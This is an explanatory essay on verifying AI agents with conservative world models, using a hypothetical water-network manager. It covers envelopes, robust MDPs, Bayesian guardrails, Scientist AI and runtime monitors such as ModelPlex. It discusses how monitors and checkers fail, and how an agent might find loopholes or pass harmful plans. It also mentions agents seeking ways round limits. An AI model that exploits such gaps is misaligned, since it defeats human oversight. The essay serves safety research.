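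Operators can recover some of the lost pumping by reading the gauge between plans. If the level rises at the forecast rate, the gauge will read 8.4 metres after the three approved hours. A fourth hour could then raise the level to 9.6 metres at most, so the checker approves that hour too. The town gets the same four hours of pumping as it would have with the forecast, but with a proof at each stage. This works only for actions that operators can stop in time, which rules out closing a valve fast, because the resulting surge is over in seconds.

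### Sound abstractions

A model is a *sound overapproximation* of a system if it allows everything the system can do. It may also allow things that never happen. Dalrymple and colleagues define a related term, *sound abstraction*, for models that describe the system's state in less than full detail.

For example, a model of a water tank might record only which one-metre band the water level is in. For each starting band, it gives the bands the level could be in after an hour of filling. The model is a sound abstraction if these always include the band the real level ends up in, wherever in the starting band it began.

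A coarse description causes more false alarms. A level of 6 metres falls in the band from 6 to 7. If water can rise by up to 1.2 metres an hour, water in that band could reach 8.2 metres after one hour, so the model must count the band from 8 to 9 as possible. Water in that band could reach 10.2 metres after another hour. The checker therefore rejects a two-hour plan, although the real level could not exceed 8.4 metres.

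An envelope also differs from a probability distribution in that it doesn't specify which rises between 0.5 and 1.2 are likely, so the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. If the engineers treated every rise in the range as equally likely, and each hour as independent of the others, they would calculate about a 7 per cent chance of exceeding 10 metres in four hours. But on a day when customers are away, the level might rise by 1.2 metres every hour, and the four-hour plan would certainly fail. The nondeterministic model allows for such days without requiring an estimate of how common they are.

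### Worst-case probabilities

The specification for the water network allows a small probability of failure, which engineers can represent with a *robust Markov decision process* but not with a plain set of outcomes. A Markov decision process is a model made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the robust version, engineers give a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate, and judge each policy by how it performs under the worst probabilities in the set.

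Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory in the mid-2000s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains how it resembles a game against an opponent, who in this case picks the transition probabilities. To check a plan, let F_n(s) be the highest possible probability that it fails within n steps from state s, and let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of transition probabilities allowed for the plan's action a in that state. For a safe state s,

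F_n(s) = max Σ p(s′ | s, a) · F_{n−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum is over every p in 𝒫(s, a). F is 1 in any unsafe state, and F₀ is 0 in any safe one. If the true probabilities lie in the sets, the plan's true failure probability is no higher than F_n(s).

Suppose the chance that the tank's inlet valve jams open and floods the tank is between one in 100,000 and one in 25,000 for each hour of pumping. The chance of a flood during a three-hour plan is then between 0.003 and 0.012 per cent. The specification allows at most 0.01 per cent, so the checker rejects that plan but accepts a two-hour plan, whose worst case is 0.008 per cent.

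This step-by-step calculation requires an assumption called *rectangularity*, under which the opponent can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each action in each state. Grand-Clément shows how this assumption makes the best policies efficient to compute, but it can also overstate the danger. Suppose exactly one of two relief valves has jammed, and nobody knows which. An agent that tries one and then the other will lower the pressure. But a model that treats the valves separately allows both to be jammed, so the checker rejects the plan. Researchers have looked for sets of possible models that keep such connections, for instance in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018).

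The engineers still need evidence that the true probabilities lie in the sets. To be 95 per cent confident that the valve jams less than once in 25,000 hours, they would need about 75,000 hours of pumping without a jam, which is more than eight years. They have no such record for a valve the agent has just installed.

### Testing an envelope against data

Engineers can test an envelope by checking whether real measurements stay inside it. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, gave the test a formal basis. The *reachable set* at time t contains every reading that a system could give at that time under a given series of commands. A real system is *reachset conformant* to a model if

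the system's reachable set at time t ⊆ the model's reachable set at time t

for every time t and every series of commands. If the model's set contains no unsafe reading, then the system's smaller set can't contain one either.

This condition is weaker than requiring the model to reproduce how events unfold. In an example from Roehm and colleagues, a quantity swings between −0.5 and 0.5, but the model holds it constant at some unknown value between −1 and 1. The model never reproduces the swing, but its range always contains the real value, so it can be used to prove that the quantity never exceeds 1. It can't be used to prove that the quantity keeps returning to zero. The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this condition with others and gives guidance on which to use for which problem.

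To test an envelope, engineers run the system, compute the model's reachable set for the same commands, and look for a measurement that falls outside it by more than the measurement error. With the envelope of 0.5 to 1.2, the tank's level should be between 7 and 8.4 metres after two hours. If the gauge is accurate to 5 centimetres, a reading of 8.43 doesn't refute the envelope, because the true level might be 8.38, but a reading of 8.5 does, because the true level must be at least 8.45.

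Test readings can't prove that the envelope contains everything, because the definition covers every series of commands and engineers can run only some of them. Roehm and colleagues therefore describe their method as a search for counterexamples, and say that conformance can't in practice be formally shown for a real system. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) presents a software tool for such checks, and likewise claims only that verification results transfer to all "previous observations" of the system.

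Well-chosen tests make engineers more likely to find a counterexample if there is one. Roehm and colleagues choose commands that take the model through different parts of its reachable set. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) describes generating tests by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Both approaches can find new combinations of known commands, but neither can test a pump that the agent hasn't bought yet.

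### Envelopes for brakes, cars and robots

Researchers now often fit the envelope to the data by looking for the smallest one that contains every measurement. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does this for robots that touch objects, where different equations apply before and after contact. Another team fitted an envelope to a self-driving Volkswagen Passat, using 20 short drives that included lane changes and a slalom. The envelope for the car's position measured at most 22 centimetres across the road and 47 centimetres along it, which the team considered narrow enough for these manoeuvres.

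In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) studied a car brake on a test bench. Their model has ten state variables and predicts the brake pressure and braking torque for a second and a half. They started with ordinary equations, added an adjustable allowance for error in six places, and made the allowances just large enough for the predicted range to cover six test runs at various temperatures, some with wet or corroded surfaces. Two further runs also stayed within that range.

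They also prove how much such a fit guarantees. On average over possible sets of test runs, the probability that a new run stays inside the envelope is at least

1 − (number of fitted allowances) / (number of test runs + 1).

With six allowances and six runs, the guarantee is only about 14 per cent. The true figure may be much higher, but Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would require many more runs. With six allowances, a guarantee of 99.99 per cent would require about 60,000 runs.

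The formula also requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it could equally have been one of them. All the test runs used the same command, a constant pressure of 54 bar. The guarantee therefore covers other runs with that command under a similar mix of conditions, but not runs with an untested command.

The team then doubled a setting in the brake's software that controls how strongly it corrects the pressure. In the next run, the brake left the old envelope between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. To cover that one run, the team had to make the allowance for the torque reading 2.7 times larger. Lützow and colleagues say that after such a change nobody can give a statistical guarantee until there are enough new measurements. In the meantime, they suggest widening the envelope by a margin based on engineering judgement. The town's manager writes its own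 control code, so every new version could require new measurements.

Their main theorem makes some changes easier to handle. If engineers have a conformant model of each part of a system, and the parts feed into one another, run side by side or form feedback loops, the combined model is conformant too. When the manager replaces a valve, the engineers would need a new envelope only for the valve, and they could measure it on a bench. But the combined model has a wider envelope. For the brake, the model assembled from separate parts gave wider predictions than one fitted to the whole system.

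The theorem assumes that each part's envelope holds for every input the part could receive. If the agent ran the pump backwards, an envelope that is sound only at forward speeds would not be enough. The engineers must also know how the parts affect one another. If reversed flow stirs up sediment that reacts with the chlorine, the model needs a link between the pump and the water quality, which the engineers may not have thought to include.

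### The dispute over people

Engineers largely know the laws that govern brakes and pumps, but an agent that signs contracts or writes to customers needs a checker whose model also covers people. Critics of guaranteed safe AI ask how anyone could build a sound envelope for human psychology. People might respond to a message in so many ways that an envelope covering every response would include disastrous ones, and the checker would have to forbid every message. At least one critic also dismisses the claim that useful sound envelopes are feasible.

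Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to produce a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must show that the plan meets the specification whichever of these behaviours occur. The model stays readable because nobody has to predict which ones will.

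How well this works depends on how people can affect the outcome. Suppose the town has 10,000 homes, each of which can draw at most 0.2 litres of water a second. Whatever people's motives, they can't draw more than 2,000 litres a second in total. That envelope is sound but useless, because the mains can't carry nearly that much, so every plan would fail the check.

A narrower envelope requires an assumption about behaviour. If each home has a 5 per cent chance of drawing water at any moment, independently of the others, average demand is 100 litres a second, and demand will almost never differ from that by more than 22. Engineers can plan for this range without knowing why people use water. But an agent that can send messages could make households' choices depend on each other. If it tells customers that the water will be off tomorrow, thousands of them may fill their baths at once. The narrow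 envelope is therefore reasonable for an agent that only runs pumps, but unsound if the agent can also write to customers.

Nondeterminism can still work when a plan doesn't depend on what people do. An envelope for the supplier in the manager's electricity contract has to include a power cut at the worst possible moment, so the checker rejects the contract. If the manager adds a standby generator that can run the pumps, the plan may pass without the engineers having to estimate how likely a cut is.

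No such backup exists when the harm is to a person's judgement. If the specification forbids manipulating customers, the model has to include every way a message might influence its reader. The critics' objection seems right here, and defenders of the approach largely concede it, since they don't recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

They recommend it for narrower tasks in fields with well-understood science, such as running power grids or supply chains, and hope that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. In one of their more ambitious examples, they suggest we could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but would also rule out some useful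 gene therapies. The method relies on finding a step that every route to the harm must include, so it is sound only if no route avoids that step.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to mix levels of rigour, so engineers could combine a proven model of the control code with a rough model of customers. But if a plan's safety depends on how customers behave, the guarantee is no better than the customer model.

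They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if sufficiently accurate world models can exist. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the engineers can build one. An agent also needs to know only one plan that works, whereas a sound envelope must contain everything that might happen under each plan it is used to approve.

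### A one-sided claim about every action

Containment has to hold for every action the checker might pass, because an agent that searches for passing plans may need only one action where it fails. But containment only rules out understating danger, so the model's builders can overstate it as much as they like. In the ten-state network, a model that is right about every action and outcome must get all 270 of its numbers exactly right, whereas an envelope needs only a range for each number that includes the true value.

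Checking a single specification requires even less. If the only rule is that the level in the tank must stay below 10 metres, an actual rise of 0.3 metres in an hour does no harm when the smallest rise in the envelope is 0.5 metres. The envelope must contain every possible outcome only if engineers want safety proofs to carry over for every possible specification. If it leaves an outcome out, someone could write a rule that forbids that outcome, and the checker would wrongly pass a plan that leads to it. So an envelope, like any other model, can be adequate for one purpose and not for another.

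If nobody has measured an action, the engineers can also let its envelope include every outcome. Containment is then trivially true, and the checker will reject any plan that uses the action. The engineers need evidence only for actions with narrow envelopes. For familiar machinery in familiar conditions, a model that overstates danger can therefore replace an accurate one, although the checker will reject some useful plans.

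**This approach works for an open-ended agent only if the model can detect which actions are unfamiliar.** When the manager replaced the town's valves, the command to close a valve stayed the same. The checker would have applied the narrow envelope fitted to the old valves, which took a minute to close, and passed a plan that sent a surge down the main. The brake also left its envelope when its software changed but the command did not. A monitor might detect the change, but probably too late in the case of the valve.

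To rule out such cases, the engineers would have to show that nothing missing from the model's description of the state can push an action's effects outside the envelope. That claim covers everything the agent might change, including things the engineers never thought to record, so no number of tests on the old valves could have established it.

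## Can uncertainty over many models supply the missing caution?

A conservative envelope works for an open-ended agent only if the checker can detect unfamiliar actions. One proposal is to keep many models that fit the records and compare their predictions for each plan. The predictions should mostly agree for actions that the records cover but may differ for new ones, and the checker can count that disagreement against the plan.

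### Three theories about a water main

Suppose the manager wants to send water at full pressure through an old main that the town has hardly used for years. The engineers have three theories about its condition. Each theory starts with a *prior weight*, its probability before anyone looks at the records. The engineers multiply each prior weight by the probability of the records under that theory, then rescale the three results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled numbers are the theories' *posterior weights*.

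| Theory | Posterior weight | Risk of a burst | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main is sound | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The main is corroded | 0.09 | 2% | 0.18% |
| The main is cracked | 0.01 | 60% | 0.60% |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, 0.87 per cent, so a checker with a limit of 1 per cent passes the plan. But if the main is corroded or cracked, the risk is above the limit.

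If the weights are right, the average is the correct probability, and a town that accepts a 1 per cent risk should go ahead. But the weights depend on the priors, which the engineers may have chosen with little evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose relying on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The three theories here are a simplified example that isn't from their paper, but its formulas apply to them directly.

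### Bounds for independent and dependent data

The simpler result assumes that the records are independent samples from a fixed distribution. Let w(τ) be the posterior weight of theory τ, and h(τ) the risk of harm that τ assigns to the plan. The checker finds the theory with the largest product w(τ) · h(τ) and uses that theory's h as its bound on the risk. In the table, that theory is the cracked main, so the bound is 60 per cent and the plan fails the check.

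The proof is short. Let T be the true theory and C the one with the largest product. Once T has the largest weight of all,

w(T) · h(C) ≥ w(C) · h(C) ≥ w(T) · h(T),

and so h(C) is at least h(T). With enough data the true theory will come to have the largest weight, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed. Until then the bound can be wrong. If the main really is cracked but that theory has a weight of only 0.001, its product is 0.06 per cent. The checker then picks the corroded main and reports a bound of 2 per cent when the risk is 60.

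The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of records. A learning agent violates the independence assumption, because its next action depends on what it has seen.

Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which requires neither independence nor distinct theories. The weight of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ, the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating 1/w(T) as the price of a share. On average this price never rises from one step to the next, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy the share, sell it after the rise and profit on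 average.

To use this, the checker ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any plausible theory gives.

| Cut-off α | Theories that count as plausible | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.091 | Sound | 0.1% |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.091 | Sound, corroded | 2% |
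| 0.01 or lower | Sound, corroded, cracked | 60% |

The engineers can't choose α freely. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

Suppose each theory about the main had a prior of one third. For 95 per cent confidence α must be below 0.0167, so the engineers could set it at 0.016 and get a bound of 2 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence it must be below 0.0033, which raises the bound to 60 per cent. The specification for the water network allows one failure in 10,000. To match that with 99.99 per cent confidence in the bound, the engineers would need α below one in 30,000, and a theory with a weight of about one in 30,000 could then block a plan. If thousands of theories shared the prior, the cut-off would be lower still.

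In return, the bound holds simultaneously for every plan and at every time. Engineers don't need to know which plans the agent will propose, and searching through a million of them does not make the bound more likely to fail. But the bound depends on exact posterior weights, which nobody can compute for a realistic list of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for the cautious theory. Their list of open problems includes ensuring that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

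### A game with exploding machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a small game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and has to learn which features raise the payout. Each of the 1,024 possible answers is a theory. The agent seeks high payouts, but a payout above a fixed limit makes the machine explode and ends the game.

Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, the results depended heavily on the cut-off, α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little but seldom blew up a machine. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average over all theories. The formula for independent data was about as restrictive as a low α, though the game violates its assumptions.

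Each theory had a prior of one in 1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires α below about one in 20,000. At values that low, the guardrail rejects nearly every action, including many harmless ones. More data may not solve this. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories that wrongly predict harm could remain consistent with any amount of data, and they leave open how to limit the resulting overcaution.

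### An agent that avoids firsts

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the agent. Their agent selects world models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until the selected models hold more than a share β of the total weight. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

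Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a pump running in reverse. The agent's list includes a model that is identical to the true one until the pump first runs in reverse, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as nobody reverses the pump, the records fit both models equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the zero-reward model. Reversing the pump then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

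If w_E is the prior weight of the gloomy model for event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E.

With w_E at one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 99.999999 per cent. The designers don't have to describe or recognise E, provided a program can detect it within the limits that define the agent's list of models. The true model also has to be on the list. Cohen and Hutter point out that a list of essentially all computable models would make this assumption harmless, but nobody could calculate with such a list. Their agent is practical only when the list is very simple.

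Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. This applies to harmless new actions as well as disastrous ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic manager would not buy a new type of valve or sign a new type of contract unless the mentor did it first.

The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of a half, and the agent learns to pick the better option more than half the time. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, though the paper doesn't establish how long that takes. This could be a worthwhile trade-off for the water network, but it gives up most of what makes an agent open-ended.

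### Models that agree and are wrong

A practical substitute for a vast list of models is an *ensemble*, a handful of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, brought this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from records alone. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the models' estimated uncertainty is high. MOReL treats any step on which the models disagree too much as ending the run with a very low reward. Both methods encourage the agent to stay close to actions that the records cover.

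But an ensemble contains only the models that training happens to produce. Suppose five models of the town's pump all make flow proportional to speed, with factors between 0.98 and 1.02. At a speed of 10 they predict flows from 9.8 to 10.2, and in reverse, at a speed of −10, they predict flows from −9.8 to −10.2. Their predictions are as close together for the reversed pump as for normal running, but they all get the direction of the water wrong. A model of a centrifugal pump would correctly predict forward flow in reverse, but nothing in the records would lead training to produce one.

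**Disagreement can reveal a danger only if at least one of the models predicts it.** The theorems have the same limit, since they hold only if the true model is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only two theories give it a 90 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of heads. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. One theory is then ahead of the other by 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) to one. With more tosses the lead keeps changing, so the posterior repeatedly puts almost all its probability on a false theory.

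A theory close to the truth may still predict poorly what a new action, such as reversing the pump, will do. With independent data, the weight settles on the theories closest to the truth, but closeness here is measured by how well they predict further data of the same kind.

A better reply is that someone can add the missing theory. The dependent-data theorem allows two theories to make identical predictions about the records. If the engineers include the theory that "a reversed pump still pushes water west", years of running the pump forward will never change its weight relative to the proportional rule. A checker with a low enough cut-off will keep including that theory while the question remains open. Bengio and colleagues also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. An engineer could then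 add a theory about the pump without describing the rest of the town.

They apply similar reasoning to an agent that tampers with the evidence. In the water network, harm might be defined as contaminated water under one theory, and only as a sensor reading that shows contamination under another. As long as the sensor works, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so a cautious checker keeps both. If tampering also counts as harmful under the theory about real contamination, the checker can reject a plan to disable the sensor before any agent has tried it.

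Uncertainty over many models supplies caution about a danger if a person or a program has proposed a theory that includes it. Including every imaginable danger brings back the problem of Cohen and Hutter's agent, because every harmless new action ends in disaster under some theory. Only the priors distinguish reasonable fears from unreasonable ones, and the records can't correct those priors until someone takes the action.

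### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, relaxes the requirement that some hypothesis be exactly right. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that no agent could work with a list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent.

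In their framework, each hypothesis works like a robust Markov decision process, with a set of probability distributions for each action. The actual distribution may be any of these at each step, and it may depend on what the agent did earlier. A hypothesis counts as true if the actual distribution always lies in its set, so several hypotheses can be true together. For the town, one hypothesis might be that the pipes obey the friction formula and that customers draw between 80 and 120 litres a second, with no claim about how demand varies within that range. Each hypothesis is a kind of conservative envelope, and the agent learns from experience which ones to rely on.

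Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. Where learning is possible, the agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds this benchmark. The method still requires a true hypothesis, though this requirement is much weaker than before. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees nothing, so a useful guarantee needs a true hypothesis that rules something out. If every informative hypothesis assumes that valves close slowly, the surge from a valve that closes in two seconds falsifies them all. Because the agent learns by acting, a limit on its regret doesn't rule out a disaster while it learns. Appel and Kosoy also do not claim that their algorithm could run in a reasonable time.

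*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this type, built for very small problems. In one test, the agent chooses repeatedly between an option that gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and one that does so 30 per cent of the time, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the better option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse case without assigning a probability. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the option they rated highest.

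| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Refusing to put a probability on the danger protected the agent when that probability would have been badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, however, the agent had 99 times as much regret as the Bayesian agent, about as much as it would have from choosing the poorer option 99 times. The Bayesian agent still had a catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs, so whether the extra regret is too much depends on how bad a catastrophe is.

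Both agents' models allowed for a trap, just as the list of theories in the game with exploding machines always included the true one. These experiments therefore test what happens when the weights are wrong or the cut-off is badly chosen, but not what happens when every model leaves out the danger.

### Scientist AI

Bengio is now trying to build a guardrail for real AI agents. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, and its researchers are developing Scientist AI, which would monitor other AI systems.

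Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains how the Predictor would check its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate the probability that the answer would cause harm, and the probability of the same harm if it gave no answer. If the added risk is above a threshold, the system returns "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that they would at 55 per cent and the chance that its answer would lead to harm at 30 per cent, so the user gets no answer. LawZero expects the same technology to check other AI systems' actions and block harmful ones.

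In this description, the guardrail compares a single estimate of added risk with a threshold. Unless LawZero makes the estimate itself cautious, it would be close to the average of 0.87 per cent for the old water main, so a guardrail with a 1 per cent limit would allow the plan.

LawZero's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), mainly addresses another danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. The training rewards the Predictor only for how well it explains and predicts the data, never for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the main result as an argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. That would matter for a checker, because a checker with its own goals might pass harmful plans on purpose.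 But a Predictor with no goals can still be wrong about situations nobody has tested, such as running a particular pump backwards.

For unfamiliar cases, LawZero relies on the Predictor to learn causal mechanisms that, like good scientific theories, hold in new situations. The system is still in development, and LawZero acknowledges that the proposal's assumptions need testing. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components. LawZero says the Canadian and German governments committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September. Once a working Predictor exists, its developers could test its harm estimates on kinds of action withheld from its training data.

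## Can the agent be held to questions the model has been validated for?

Keeping many models protects the town only against dangers that somebody has thought to include. The town could instead limit the agent to plans that can be checked using the model only in ways engineers have tested. For example, it could let the agent run pumps and valves within tested ranges, but forbid it to buy parts or sign contracts. Engineers in other fields already trust models and machines only within stated limits.

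### Stated uses and operating conditions

ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, published the standard V&V 40 in 2018 for computer models that help assess medical devices. Engineers who follow it write down the question the model will help answer and its context of use, which here means the model's role in answering that question. They validate the model for that use rather than in general. To decide how much evidence they need, they judge the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the decision rests on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. Suppose a manufacturer has used a model of a stent to choose which prototypes to test, and now wants the model to replace some of the tests. The equations haven't changed, but the engineers have to assess the risk again and may need new experiments. They can reuse old results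 only if they're relevant to the new role.

Developers of automated cars define an *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If the car leaves those conditions, the system must hand over to a driver or, if it is built to drive without one, stop the car safely. Developers who want to add snow or a new city to the domain need evidence that the system works under those conditions.

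A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, so its operational design domain mostly describes its surroundings. The manager can acquire new kinds of action, so its domain would have to list the weather, the demand, the permitted actions and the equipment on which engineers tested those actions.

Someone or something also has to notice when the conditions no longer hold. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a University of York post, discusses a self-driving car that engineers validated under particular weather and sensing conditions. On the road, the car must keep checking those conditions and, if visibility drops, work out what that means for safe driving. Zou argues that current world models often leave such assumptions outside the model. A confident forecast may therefore give no sign that the car has left the conditions it was validated for.

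Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a post from July 2026, revises a framework of principles for overseeing AI to require that anyone deploying a system that relies on a learned world model first show that the model is valid for its intended use. This duty applies when the system's inferences control physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification, whatever type of model it uses. Deployers must also measure how safely the system behaves at the edge of its demonstrated competence. The post doesn't specify what evidence is enough, because the science of evaluating world models is incomplete, and it doesn't limit how broad an intended use may be. A utility could state its intended use as "managing the town's water" without specifying which actions the model has to cover.

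### Checking the model during operation

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof about a model carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe a way to check, while the system runs, whether the model is adequate for that run rather than in general. In Parker's terms, this is adequacy in an instance.

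Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow and will make its next decision within a time ε. If x is the current level and m the maximum, the tank in the model can't overflow as long as the level rises at a rate f that satisfies

f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

The town's tank has a maximum level of 10 metres. If the level is 9.2 metres and the next decision is at most an hour away, the agent may raise the level by up to 0.8 metres an hour. Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, to turn such a model into three tests called monitors. The hard computation happens in advance, so the monitors do only simple arithmetic during operation.

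| Monitor | When it runs | What it tests | Result for the tank at 9.2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action | Whether the proof allows this action in this state | The planned rise may be at most 0.8 metres in the next hour |
| Prediction monitor | Before the action | Whether the system would stay safe if it departed from the model by a stated amount | The planned rise may be at most 0.5 metres, if the real rise could exceed the plan by 0.3 |
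| Model monitor | After the action | Whether the readings fit the model | After a planned rise of 0.5 metres, the level should be about 9.7 |

Suppose the agent plans a rise of 0.5 metres in an hour, but the level rises by 0.75 metres to 9.95. The model monitor detects the mismatch, and a fallback controller takes over and stops the pump. The tank doesn't overflow, because the prediction monitor left room for the error. Without the prediction monitor, the agent could have planned a rise of 0.8 metres, and the same error would have taken the level to 10.25 metres before the alarm.

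Engineers don't need to know the network's true equations to use this test. If the readings pass, the model allows the step the network took, and the proof covers every step the model allows. The test may give false alarms, but a pass is reliable if the readings are.

An agent can plan inventively while its commands stay within a tested range. The controller monitor tests only the command, not how the agent arrived at it, so the manager could rewrite its control code every day as long as every pump command went through the monitor. The proof also allows the controller to act more often than every ε, so code that adjusts the pumps every second would not invalidate it.

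But the limits have to hold against an agent that looks for ways round them, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

### Alarms that come after the damage

The model monitor compares the state before an action with the state after it, so it can't prevent the first harm that the model fails to predict. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the system may already be unsafe by the time the monitor detects a mismatch. The prediction monitor avoids this problem only if the system stays within the stated distance from the model. They write that safety guarantees are impossible without any limit on that distance.

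A limit of 0.3 metres an hour may be reasonable for the tank, because its level changes slowly and engineers know how much water the pump can move. No such limit works for the fast-closing valve. A prediction monitor that allowed for the surge the valve causes would reject every command, and one that allowed for a smaller surge would pass the command that bursts the pipe.

A monitor can also miss a problem because it checks only the quantities the model describes and the sensors measure. If reversed flow stirs up sediment, the pressure and tank level may still match the predictions while the water turns brown. After the manager signs an electricity contract, every reading may fit the model for months before the supplier cuts the power.

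The fallback has a similar weakness. Mitsch and Platzer take the fallback action from the verified controller in the model, but it takes over when the readings have shown that the model is wrong. Its safety therefore depends on a limit to the model's error. Stopping the pump is a good fallback when the tank is nearly full, but it can't repair a pipe or cancel a contract. Monitors work best when harm builds up slowly, sensors can detect it early, and operators can stop or reverse the action.

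### Agents that learn under a monitor

ModelPlex responds to a mismatch by taking control away from the usual controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) instead give more freedom to the agent, which learns by trial and error. As long as the last observed step fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that have been proved safe. After a step that doesn't fit, it may choose any action. They reason that the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe, so the agent might as well look for its own way back to conditions that fit the model.

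They tested this in a simulation of a car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from all 12,848 starting positions where a crash was avoidable. In the disturbed version, the simulation had a 5 per cent chance of suddenly shrinking the gap between the cars, a possibility the model left out.

| Agent and simulation | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
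|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, model accurate | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted, model accurate | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted, with disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unrestricted, with disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restricted agent was safe but not yet good at its task. It lost the other car from 96 per cent of the starting positions, but it kept a steady distance more than six times as often as the unrestricted agent. Fulton and Platzer suggest that the restriction makes learning more efficient. Restricting an agent therefore need not reduce its performance.

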